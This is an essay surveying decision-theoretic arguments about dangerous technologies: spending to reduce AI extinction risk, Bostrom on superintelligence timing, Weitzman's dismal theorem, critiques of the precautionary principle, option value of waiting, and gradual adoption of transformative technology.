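Besides proceeding or refraining, people can spend money to make the technology safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI anyway and asks how much the added safety would be worth.

American agencies usually value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent and gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response.

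The right amount to spend also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. In the central case, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Counting only people already alive, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

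These sums are enormous, and a government could reasonably doubt that anyone knows how to spend them well. The result is still useful to anyone looking for an option between a ban and unrestricted development, because it shows that even a fairly small probability of catastrophe can justify expensive precautions.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom has written two papers on whether to delay powerful technology, and they reach very different answers because they count different people.

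In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counts everyone who might ever live. He supposes that about 10 billion people could live around an average star, and that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars. Every second of delay in settling them would then mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom still argues that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of that time is at least 10 million years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

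*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view and counts only people who are alive now. For them, Bostrom argues, developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone will die anyway without a medical breakthrough. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If a safe superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their yearly chance of dying would be about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now gives people more years on average than never launching it if

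(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

This figure depends heavily on how well the medicine works. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33 per cent. The figure also comes from comparing launching now only with never launching. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting while safety improves, the best choice in his model is usually to wait if the initial risk is high, but often for only a few years. The delay is short if safety improves very quickly, because the danger soon falls, and also if it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Discounting future years or giving later years of life less value usually lengthens the delay.

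The ten-year delay in the earlier example shows how far apart the two views are. Halving the one-time risk from 10 to 5 per cent raised civilization's chance of survival from 90 to 93 per cent. But a person who also has a one-in-forty chance each year of dying from other causes has only about a 76 per cent chance of living through the ten years, and about a 72 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 90 per cent if the launch happens now. For a healthy 20-year-old, the delay raises the chance of survival from 90 to about 92 per cent. Bostrom points out that the young and the old therefore have reason to disagree about the delay, even if only present people count.

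Critics have sharply attacked the 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. In an online discussion, one reader complained that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Someone replying defended the person-affecting view as part of a more complicated ethical position, but denied that it was correct overall. The paper says that its models do not imply any particular policy.

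The two papers are compatible, since Bostrom had already written in 2003 that a person-affecting view would put more weight on speed. But the views disagree about how much is lost if future people never exist, so a better estimate of the danger wouldn't settle the matter. Someone who considers this a great loss should accept very long delays for small gains in safety, while someone who considers it no loss should accept much less delay.

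### "The probabilities are invented"

Nobody has measured the chance that an untested technology will kill everyone, and Jones acknowledges that the yearly risks in his first model are made up. When γ is 1, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes the best policy from running the AI for 40 years to never starting it. A critic could fairly say that the result of such a calculation is only the original guess in another form.

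The best response is to try many guesses and see whether the answer changes. Jones does this in his paper on spending, running 10 million simulations with the extinction risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent and wide ranges for how much the money reduces that risk and how much a life is worth. On average, the best policy is to spend 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. In about 65 per cent of the simulations, the best policy is to spend at least 1 per cent, while in a third it is to spend nothing, mostly because the risk is very low or the money does little to reduce it.

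This is better evidence than a single guess, though Jones also had to choose the ranges. If nearly every plausible probability leads to the same decision, people can act without knowing which one is right. If the decision changes within the plausible range, the calculation can't settle it, but it can still show what they most need to find out. They may then have reason to wait for more information. They should also allow for the possibility that the whole estimate is based on a mistake.

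### "Tiny chances of vast losses take over"

If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh everything else. Suppose extinction would prevent 10²³ people from living, roughly the number Bostrom thinks our supercluster could hold at one time. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in ten billion would then save 10 trillion lives on average, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. A government that believed this should be willing to impoverish everyone for a very small improvement in safety.

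In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley accept that the argument from future generations has this consequence and conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on that argument. But they think governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Vast benefits can dominate the calculation in the same way. When γ is exactly 1, the chance of infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is one reason to prefer a higher γ, which caps the value of consumption. If there is also a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be, sufficiently small probabilities stop mattering. But if the limit comes from the value of lives leveling off as their number grows, saving a billion people matters less when many billions of others are already safe, which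 few people believe.

Sometimes the large numbers in an expected-value calculation cancel. In Jones's first model, the size of the population and the value of the whole future multiply both the benefit and the loss, so neither affects how long people should run the AI. The possible loss dominates the calculation when extinction would destroy a vast future but success would bring only a modest, short-lived benefit. If the technology would permanently improve that future, the possible benefit is vast too.

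### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman expressed the worry about extreme losses mathematically in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He proved in his "dismal theorem" that, under certain conditions, there is no limit to how much people should give up today for one extra unit of guaranteed consumption in the future, because they might be almost destitute by then and the extra unit would be immensely valuable.

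If γ is 2, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable when consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, and 10,000 times as valuable when it falls to a hundredth. If each further tenfold fall is only ten times less likely than the one before, it adds ten times as much to the dollar's expected value as the previous fall did, and the total is infinite. If each were 1,000 times less likely, the additions would shrink and the total would be finite.

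A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman derived a fat tail from the scarcity of data. People have to estimate how variable the future is from a limited number of past observations, so they cannot exclude the possibility that it is much more variable than the record suggests. Allowing for this turns an ordinary bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution. This matters for untestable dangers because relevant observations are especially scarce.

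The theorem also assumes that the utility of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman recognized that a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be would make the total finite, but he warned that the answer could then depend heavily on the limit chosen.

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem's conditions do not hold in many realistic cases. The infinite result disappears if the tail is thin enough or if utility has a lower bound as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus found the assumption that utility falls without limit especially implausible, because it implies that society would pay any amount to avoid even the tiniest chance of zero consumption.

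Jones's utility formula helps show why this assumption is strange. With γ at 2, it gives a life on one seventh of average American consumption a utility of zero, the same as death, and utility falls without limit as consumption drops further. In Weitzman's calculation, this formula would make the expected loss from survivors living in extreme poverty infinite, while the loss from extinction would be finite. It is hard to believe that barely surviving could be infinitely worse than everyone dying, so the formula is probably wrong for very low consumption.

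If extinction counts as the worst outcome and as a finite loss, the expected loss is also finite, so people can compare it with the benefits. A fat tail can still make that loss much larger than experience suggests, because most of it may come from disasters nobody has yet seen.

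## Refraining unless safety is shown: the case for precaution

Many people think that when a technology might cause a catastrophe, those who want to use it should first have to show that it is safe, and that everyone should refrain from using it until they do. They think expected-value calculations go wrong by allowing a large enough benefit to outweigh any finite loss, even the end of humanity.

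Views like this belong to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that require protective action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the threat is real. The best-known version, in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, is quite weak. Under it, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard to see this as more than a truism, since no reasonable rule would require full certainty before taking a cost-effective precaution. Stronger versions sometimes require people to refrain even when a cost-benefit analysis favours proceeding.

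### Gambling with humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas made one of the most uncompromising arguments for precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He argued that when humanity itself is at stake, people should give more weight to predictions of disaster than of success. If a catastrophe is doubtful but possible, they should decide as if it were certain.

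Jonas reached this rule by asking what people may gamble with. Almost everything a person does affects somebody else, so he can't avoid taking some risks with other people's interests. A statesman may even risk his nation's existence in a war if the nation would otherwise be destroyed. But he may do so only to prevent a great evil, never to improve a life that is already acceptable. Jonas thought most of the great technological gambles of his time were meant to improve life, not to save it. He also thought humanity has no right to end itself, even if an individual has a right to end his own life.

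In the payoff table, Jonas's rule means ignoring B whenever L is the end of humanity. People can then decide without knowing the probability of harm, which is useful when the danger cannot be tested. But it is unclear how to apply the rule if refraining also puts humanity at risk.

### Four conditions for maximin

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, proposed a more limited rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call the paper seminal and observe that climate ethicists now appeal to principles of this kind with increasing urgency. Gardiner started from the political philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that maximin is reasonable only in special circumstances. On Gardiner's account, people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if:

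- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have outcomes they cannot accept;
- the threats they are considering are realistic.

Stratospheric geoengineering meets some of these conditions better than others:

| Condition | Does geoengineering meet it? |
|---|---|
| Unreliable probabilities | Yes. Scientists can model some effects on temperature, but nobody can list all the possible side effects. |
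| Little interest in further gains | Only if people could live tolerably with the warming. |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Yes. Rapid warming after a sudden halt might bring down civilization. |
| Realistic threats | Yes. A war or a pandemic could stop the injections. |

The condition about further gains is the most problematic. If people refrain from geoengineering, the minimum they can count on is life on a hotter planet. They may be content with that if the warming is mild, but if it ruins harvests across whole continents, geoengineering might prevent hunger, and they would care a great deal about that gain. Gardiner's rule therefore supports refraining when the warming is mild, but it gives no guidance when the warming is severe and people are most tempted to proceed.

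Sending powerful messages to extraterrestrials meets this condition more easily, because people can live well without alien science. Nobody has reliable probabilities for that case either, and enslavement is plainly unacceptable. The disagreement is about whether the threat is realistic.

Without the condition that threats must be realistic, anyone could block a technology by inventing a disaster. The philosopher Hopster notes that other writers impose similar limits, including Henry Shue, who calls his an "anti-paranoia requirement". But calling a threat realistic already involves a rough judgement about its probability. Gardiner can answer that this is much easier than estimating p, because people can often tell a threat with a known mechanism from a fantasy without assigning a numerical probability to either.

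Still, this condition can make a precautionary rule less careful than an expected-value rule. Suppose L is a million times B, and a regulator dismisses any threat that seems less likely than one in ten thousand. The regulator would then ignore a one-in-a-hundred-thousand threat, even though that is ten times the break-even probability.

*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, rejects the search for a central rule. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that no single formula can capture them all. This is plausible for sailors, who have a long record of shipwrecks to learn from. People deciding about an untestable danger have no such record, so they need a general rule more than sailors do.

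### Small risks of ruin add up

A gambler who loses his entire fortune cannot keep playing to win it back. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call this kind of loss "ruin" and argue that policy-makers should never risk it for the whole of humanity or the living world.

If each gamble has an independent probability p of ruin, the probability of ruin after n gambles is

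1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 1 per cent risk may seem tolerable, but anyone who takes it 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of ruin.

| Risk per gamble | After 10 gambles | After 100 gambles | After 1,000 gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 per cent | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Taleb and his co-authors criticize the habit of judging each gamble separately. If taking a small risk of ruin seems reasonable once, it will seem reasonable the next time for the same reason, and a society that keeps taking such risks will eventually destroy itself. They conclude that people should treat any real risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

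Under the formula, ruin becomes almost certain only if people keep taking the gamble and the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the first gamble has a 1 per cent risk and every later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however long people continue. A society that expects to adopt 100 dangerous technologies, and wants to keep the total risk of ruin below 10 per cent, can accept a risk of only about 0.1 per cent from each.

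Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This argument fails, as the doomsday argument about recombinant DNA does, because refraining may also carry some chance of ruin.

They think natural risks of global ruin are practically zero, because life has survived trillions of small variations over three billion years. That survival is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody could be alive to observe a planet where life had died out. But the fossil record suggests that natural catastrophes are rare on a human timescale. Major extinctions have come millions of years apart, and if one happened every ten million years, the chance in any century would be about one in 100,000. That figure leaves out man-made dangers, which may make refraining much less safe.

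### Which technologies could cause ruin?

Taleb and his co-authors would apply their principle to only some dangerous technologies. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is good enough for small amounts of nuclear energy, because an accident could be terrible but would remain local. They would apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants and already make up much of the food supply. In 2014, almost 90 per cent of the corn and 94 per cent of the soybeans in the United States were genetically modified.

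Traditional plant breeding also changes genes, but Taleb and his co-authors think its mistakes tend to die out locally before they can spread. A modified crop can cover a large part of the world within a few years, so people might not discover a mistake until it had spread that widely.

This is a good reason to worry more about a crop than about a single power station. But it shows only that a harm could spread, not that there is a harm large enough to cause ruin. A new crop could grow on every continent and do no serious harm. Taleb and colleagues say the essential question is whether global harm is possible. If "possible" means only "not ruled out", their argument has the same gap as other arguments from mere possibility.

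### Why doubt can justify more caution

In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Rupert Read, one of Taleb's co-authors, argues that people who distrust climate models should be more worried about greenhouse gases, because an unreliable model may underestimate the damage as easily as overestimate it. He therefore treats scientific uncertainty, which opponents of precautions often cite, as a reason to take them.

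The two errors need not cancel out. Suppose, for example, that the damage from warming grows with the square of the temperature rise. If the rise is known to be 3 degrees, it causes 9 units of damage. If it is equally likely to be 1 degree or 5 degrees, the average rise is still 3 degrees, but the average damage is (1 + 25)/2, or 13 units. Greater uncertainty increases the expected damage because the extra harm at 5 degrees is larger than the harm avoided at 1 degree.

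Uncertainty can also count against a precaution. Geoengineering might reduce the damage from warming, but nobody knows all of its side effects. Taleb and his co-authors therefore prefer removing the cause of a danger to adding a new intervention against it. On this view, people should cut emissions before they consider putting particles into the stratosphere. That seems sensible as long as cutting emissions would still work in time.

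### Who has to prove what?

Critics of a technology often have to show that it is harmful before a government will restrict it. Taleb and colleagues want to reverse this burden of proof when ruin is possible, so that the technology's proponents must show that it is almost certainly safe.

There are good reasons to refrain from developing a technology unless its developers can show it is safe. Developers usually know the most about their technology and make most of the profit, while everyone else shares the danger. If critics had to wait for direct evidence of a global catastrophe, they would get it too late to do anything.

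However, a burden of proof is useful only if somebody could meet it. A drug company can run trials, but the developer of a technology with an untestable danger may have no equivalent. The only direct way to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely would be to use the technology many times without one, and the rule forbids the first use.

Taleb and his co-authors argue that experiments cannot reveal every effect of an action on some complex systems, so attempts to show a lack of harm are not reliable enough. They also think that a change to a whole system needs a very long history before the absence of harm is good evidence of safety. But a technology can't build up that history if nobody is allowed to use it, so requiring proof of safety first would ban it permanently.

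A permanent ban may still be the right decision. If a technology might end humanity and would only make food slightly cheaper, people lose little by giving it up forever. But supporters of a permanent ban should defend it openly and count what people would lose, instead of presenting it as a request for more evidence. Otherwise developers could spend years on studies that had no chance of changing the decision.

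Supporters who want the ban to be temporary need to say what evidence they would accept in place of a trial. They might accept a calculation based on well-tested physics, for example, or evidence from a similar process in nature.

*Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety* (Davies and Vinders, 2025) finds that opponents of solar geoengineering use the precautionary principle to argue against even studying it, although research is usually considered a precaution. They worry about the political effects of the research. That worry may be justified, but people who block the research can't also complain that nobody has shown the technology to be safe.

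### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent. If people must avoid every step that creates a risk of harm, they cannot approve a new crop that might damage ecosystems. But they cannot ban it either, because a ban might leave people hungry. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks, partly due to a mistaken belief that nature is benign.

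Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. A pedestrian who crosses a road risks death, but the harm would not spread to everyone else. They also say they trust nature because of its long record, and do not need to believe that it is benign. Read adds that staying at home to avoid traffic isn't really cautious, because a lack of exercise is also dangerous, and that people should ask which option is more cautious overall.

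These replies work well if only one option could cause ruin. Taleb and his co-authors treat the choice between modified crops and famine as such a case. They compare using modified crops to prevent hunger with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they point to safer remedies, noting that the United States was turning more than 40 per cent of its corn into fuel. But if there were no safer remedy and the famine could end civilization, Sunstein's objection would apply again.

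The philosopher Neil Manson developed a related objection in 2002. He considered a "catastrophe principle" under which people must take precautions against any possible catastrophe, however improbable. But the precautions might also lead to a catastrophe. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for instance, might cause an economic depression, which might cause a nuclear war. Stich made much the same point with his comparison to Pascal's wager.

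The best answer to Manson is Gardiner's condition that threats must be realistic. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, while the nuclear war scenario depends on several steps that have little evidence to support them.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, tries to avoid these problems in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring precautions to be proportional to the threat. He says proportionality requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means that, among precautions that pass this test, people should prefer those that do less harm or cost less.

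Suppose a government adopts a version of the precautionary principle that forbids any policy with a scientifically plausible path to the collapse of civilization. This version forbids geoengineering because a sudden halt to it could plausibly lead to collapse. If severe warming could too, the principle also forbids refraining from geoengineering, so the government cannot apply it consistently. The government could require stronger evidence of danger and see whether the principle then forbids only one of the two options. If it forbids only geoengineering, limiting the amount of cooling so that people could survive a sudden halt might be more efficient than a complete ban.

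Steel's requirement stops the principle from forbidding everything, but it may not settle what to do. One consistent version might rule out geoengineering while another rules out refraining from it. *Geoengineering and the Precautionary Principle* points out that the principle has many versions, which could be applied to many geoengineering strategies. A government could easily pick the version that supports what it already wants to do.

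### Is precaution incoherent?

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, makes a stronger claim than Sunstein, using two proofs to argue that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes.

The simpler proof concerns a rule under which people should choose the option less likely to cause a catastrophe, and be indifferent if the probabilities are equal. Suppose two technologies each have a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Technology A has a 0.9 per cent chance of killing half of humanity and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Technology B has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing half of humanity and a 0.9 per cent chance of killing everyone. Under this rule, A and B are equally good. But Peterson also assumes that, other things being equal, an option is better if a worse outcome is less likely, so A must be better. Supporters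 of precaution can avoid this contradiction by dropping the requirement to be indifferent.

Peterson's other proof is harder to escape. It uses a weaker rule, under which people must choose the less dangerous option only if the possible catastrophes are equally bad, their probabilities are not negligible, and one is "sufficiently" more likely than the other. He combines this with three further assumptions:

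- People can rank all the options from best to worst.
- An option that turns out better whatever happens is the better option.
- Better prospects for ordinary outcomes can exactly balance some increase in the chance of catastrophe.

Steel objects to the word "exactly" because people who can only describe outcomes as "good" or "excellent" and evidence as "some" or "strong" cannot say what would balance exactly. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objects that a catastrophe and an ordinary benefit may not be comparable at all.

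Stefánsson avoids Steel's objection by assuming only that a large enough benefit can at least make up for some small increase in the chance of catastrophe. He also assumes transitivity, which means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

For example, suppose the precautionary rule requires a planner to prefer one policy to another whenever its chance of catastrophe is at least one percentage point lower. She starts with a policy that has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, then considers ten more in turn. Each adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, but its benefits are large enough that she considers it at least as good as the one before. By transitivity, the last policy is at least as good as the first. But its chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent, so the rule requires her to prefer the first. The proof does not depend on these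 numbers, only on her being able to compare how likely the outcomes are.

A supporter of precaution could instead set a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson shows that this avoids the problem with transitivity but creates another. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, and each of twenty chemicals has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator who considers them one at a time can approve every one, but together they carry about a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, so she should not approve them all.

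This breaks a condition that Stefánsson calls "sub-alternative dominance". Roughly, if one plan is at least as good as another in every part, and the parts do not affect each other, then the whole plan should be at least as good. To be safe, he says, the regulator would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever propose, which she can't do.

This problem is much less serious than a failure of transitivity. The ruin argument even suggests that the regulator is right to worry about the whole set, because small risks add up. She could set a yearly limit instead. If all the chemicals approved in a year together added no more than 0.01 per cent, the total risk after a century would stay just below 1 per cent. But she would need numerical estimates of the risks, and she may not have any she trusts for a danger that can't be tested.

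Someone could also avoid the contradictions Stefánsson describes by refusing to accept any greater chance of catastrophe in return for ordinary benefits. Stefánsson thinks this view is too implausible to take seriously. He points out that most people support AI research despite warnings that it might cause a catastrophe, because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses. Their support shows that people accept such trade-offs, but not that they are right to. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem replies to Peterson that whether to accept them is a question of values, not rationality.

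Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the contradiction arises even if people can't compare every outcome or assign any probabilities. It requires only one case in which it is permissible to choose an option that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is almost obvious, because the precautionary rule forbids every such choice. But supporters of the rule still face the hard question of whether any benefit, such as a cure for every disease, would justify a noticeably higher risk.

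Steel rejects absolute bans on such trade-offs. According to Stefánsson, Steel takes the proofs to show which principles of standard decision theory a supporter of precaution has to give up. That position is consistent, but giving up transitivity has a serious drawback, because a planner who does so may approve each of a series of small changes and still think the result is worse than where she started.

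### Which versions survive?

Manson's objection refutes the catastrophe principle, as Sunstein's does a rule that forbids every risk. Jonas's rule is coherent for someone who would never accept a greater chance of human extinction in return for a better life, but it helps only if refraining does not also endanger humanity. Gardiner's rule is more plausible, though few technologies clearly meet all four of his conditions.

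Stewart suggests a way to combine precaution with expected value. Decision-makers start with every probability estimate that the evidence allows and keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one estimate. From those options, they choose the one whose lowest expected value across the estimates is highest.

Suppose again that L is 1,000B and that credible estimates of p run from 0.01 to 1 per cent. Proceeding has an expected value of about 0.9B under the lowest estimate and about −9B under the highest. Refraining is always worth 0. Each option is best under some estimate, so both remain under consideration, and the rule then favours refraining. If further research lowered the highest credible estimate to 0.05 per cent, proceeding would be worth at least 0.5B and the rule would favour proceeding.

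This rule gives developers a burden of proof that they might be able to meet. They have to show only that no credible estimate of the danger is above the break-even probability, not that the technology is safe. People will still argue about which estimates are credible, especially because the danger can't be tested, but they will at least know what evidence would change the decision.

Steel and the philosopher Paul Bartha have explored the opposite order, in which people first avoid catastrophe and use expected value only afterwards. This fits Jonas's view better. But if even the smallest difference in the chance of catastrophe counts, people will almost never get to the benefits. If they ignore small differences, they face Stefánsson's objections again.

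Precaution can also make sense when people know the odds. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak argues that the best foundation for precaution is the idea that worse outcomes deserve extra attention, even if their probabilities are precise. One way to do this is to square the probability of the good outcome before calculating the value of a gamble. With L at 1,000B, this lowers the break-even probability of catastrophe from about 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. Someone who reasons this way is more cautious than an expected-value calculation requires, but still accepts some risk of catastrophe if the benefit is large enough.

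Some philosophers read the precautionary principle as a rule about belief that requires unusually strong evidence before people accept that a technology is safe. The proofs by Peterson and Stefánsson do not apply to this version, because it does not rank policies. Some economists read the principle as advice to keep a choice open until people know more. Both readings can justify refraining for now without committing anyone to refrain forever.

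## Learning before committing, by waiting or by small steps

Refraining for now is better than refraining forever only if people will know more later. They might learn about a danger by waiting, through time and research without anyone using the technology, or by doing, if only use can teach them about it. People who agree on learning more before committing to a technology can still disagree sharply about what to do next, because those who expect to learn by waiting want to slow down, while those who expect to learn by doing want to start.

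In earlier examples, waiting helped because safety work made the technology less dangerous. Here the technology stays the same, and people only learn more about it.

### What an open choice is worth

Suppose a technology would bring 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 20 per cent chance that it would also do 4 units of harm in each period, for a net loss of 3 per period. People value the second period at 0.9 times the first, because they would rather have benefits sooner. The harm is serious but not catastrophic, so they can still change course in the second period unless they have made an irreversible commitment.

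| Choice | Technology is good | Technology is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to both periods now | 1.9 | −5.7 | 0.38 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then use it | 0.9 | −2.7 | 0.18 |
| Wait, learn the answer, then decide | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Use it reversibly, learn the answer, then decide | 1.9 | −3 | 0.92 |

If research during the first period will reveal whether the technology is bad, waiting is worth almost twice as much as committing now. Someone who ignored learning would compare only the first two rows and commit now. The option value of waiting, the gain from keeping the choice open until more is known, is 0.72 − 0.18, or 0.54. It comes entirely from avoiding a loss of 2.7 in the one case in five where the technology is bad.

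The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this effect in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) summarizes their finding that when people expect to learn more, irreversibility is a reason to prefer choices that leave more flexibility, even for people who are indifferent to risk. The example also assumes indifference to risk, since it only adds up expected gains and losses.

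Option value does not always justify waiting. If the chance that the technology is bad were below about 15 per cent, committing now would be better, because losing the first period's benefits would outweigh the value of the information. The value of waiting also depends on the probability, s, that the research would find a real harm. Waiting is worth 0.18 + 0.54s, which is more than the 0.38 from committing now only if s is above about 37 per cent. People who call for a pause should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn during it and how likely they are to learn it.

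### When the prospect of knowledge is a reason to use more now

In the 1974 argument, a choice made today matters because it limits later choices. Some dangers also build up with use. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for about a century, and the risk from asbestos seems to depend on how long a person has been breathing it. Gollier and his co-authors ask whether people should use less of such a substance now because they expect scientists to find out how harmful it is.

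Expecting to know more later affects caution today in two opposite ways. Better knowledge will let people adjust their use of a possibly harmful substance, so on average they will be better off and have less reason to hold back now. Someone with a possibly toxic medicine might reasonably take more of it this year if a test next year will show whether he should stop. But better knowledge also makes the future more variable, because people will use a lot of the substance after good news and very little after bad news. Prudent people prepare for that variability by being careful now.

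Which effect is larger depends on the utility function v. Economists measure risk aversion, the dislike of gambles, by −v″/v′, and prudence, the tendency to save against future risks, by −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues prove that, for small risks and for risks with only two possible outcomes, the prospect of better information reduces present use only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

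This condition is quite demanding. In the standard utility function with curvature γ, risk aversion at consumption c is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Most of Jones's calculations about AI used values above 1. Gollier and his co-authors report that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so data on how people behave do not settle whether γ is below 1.

They also give a numerical example in which each unit of the substance brings a benefit of 1 and causes damage of either 0.8 or 1.15. The two levels of damage are equally likely. They then compare useless research with research that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time:

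- When γ is 0.5, the prospect of the better research lowers the best level of use in the first period from 10 units to 4. If people also can't remove the substance faster than it decays, the best level falls below 2.
- When γ is 1, better research makes no difference unless this irreversibility matters.
- When γ is 2, better research raises the best level of use if people can remove the substance. If they can't, the two effects conflict and the result can go either way.

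Irreversibility can also count against precaution. Gollier and his co-authors cite Charles Kolstad's point that a country can't instantly get back the money it has spent on pollution controls if the pollution turns out to be harmless. A ban on a technology may likewise be hard to undo if the engineers who understood it move on to other work. Expecting to know more later is therefore a good reason to refrain when using the technology would close off later choices and refraining would not. It is a much weaker reason when people could stop using the technology at any time.

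### Adopting a fast-growing technology slowly

Most technologies spread gradually, so society can choose a pace. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy that adopts a new technology, such as generative AI, one sector at a time. If the technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors that already use it will be unable to switch back, and the harm there will continue forever. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of AI chatbots even after it becomes clear that the chatbots harm learning.

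As the years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. In the numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 per cent and falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once its possible harm, measured as a multiple of its output, is below a threshold L. If the technology suits every sector equally well, the threshold is

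L = 1 + (ρ − g)[(1 − r)/(μλη) − r/(ρ − g₀)].

Here μ is the current probability of a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that a sector can't switch back. The new technology improves at rate g and the old one at rate g₀, and r is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. People discount the future at rate ρ.

The first fraction compares the gain from switching with the chance of being stuck with the new technology when a disaster happens. The gain grows as the new technology improves relative to the old one, and the danger shrinks as years pass without a disaster, so the threshold rises and sectors with greater risks can switch. The second fraction accounts for the output a stuck sector would have had if it could return to the old technology.

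Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the possible harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output, that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and that people discount the future by 4 per cent a year. A new technology that improves by 2.6 per cent a year should then take about 40 years to reach every sector, and one that improves by 3.8 per cent should take almost 60. Under the formula, adoption is less than 6 per cent after 20 years in both cases. After 30 years, it is about 29 per cent for the slower-improving technology but only 14 per cent for the faster-improving one.

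It can make sense to adopt a better technology more slowly, because the harm grows with the technology's power. After discounting, a harm that lasts forever is worth about 71 times its first year's damage at 2.6 per cent growth, and 500 times at 3.8 per cent. The benefits of a safe technology grow in the same way, but people lose only a small part of them by waiting a few years. In sectors where the possible harm is less than the output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

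Firms left to themselves would move too fast, because they bear only part of the harm. In one example, a firm in the most dangerous sector bears less than half the harm it causes, and firms adopt the slower-growing technology everywhere about a dozen years too early. A government could let the less dangerous sectors choose freely and keep the technology out of the others until later.

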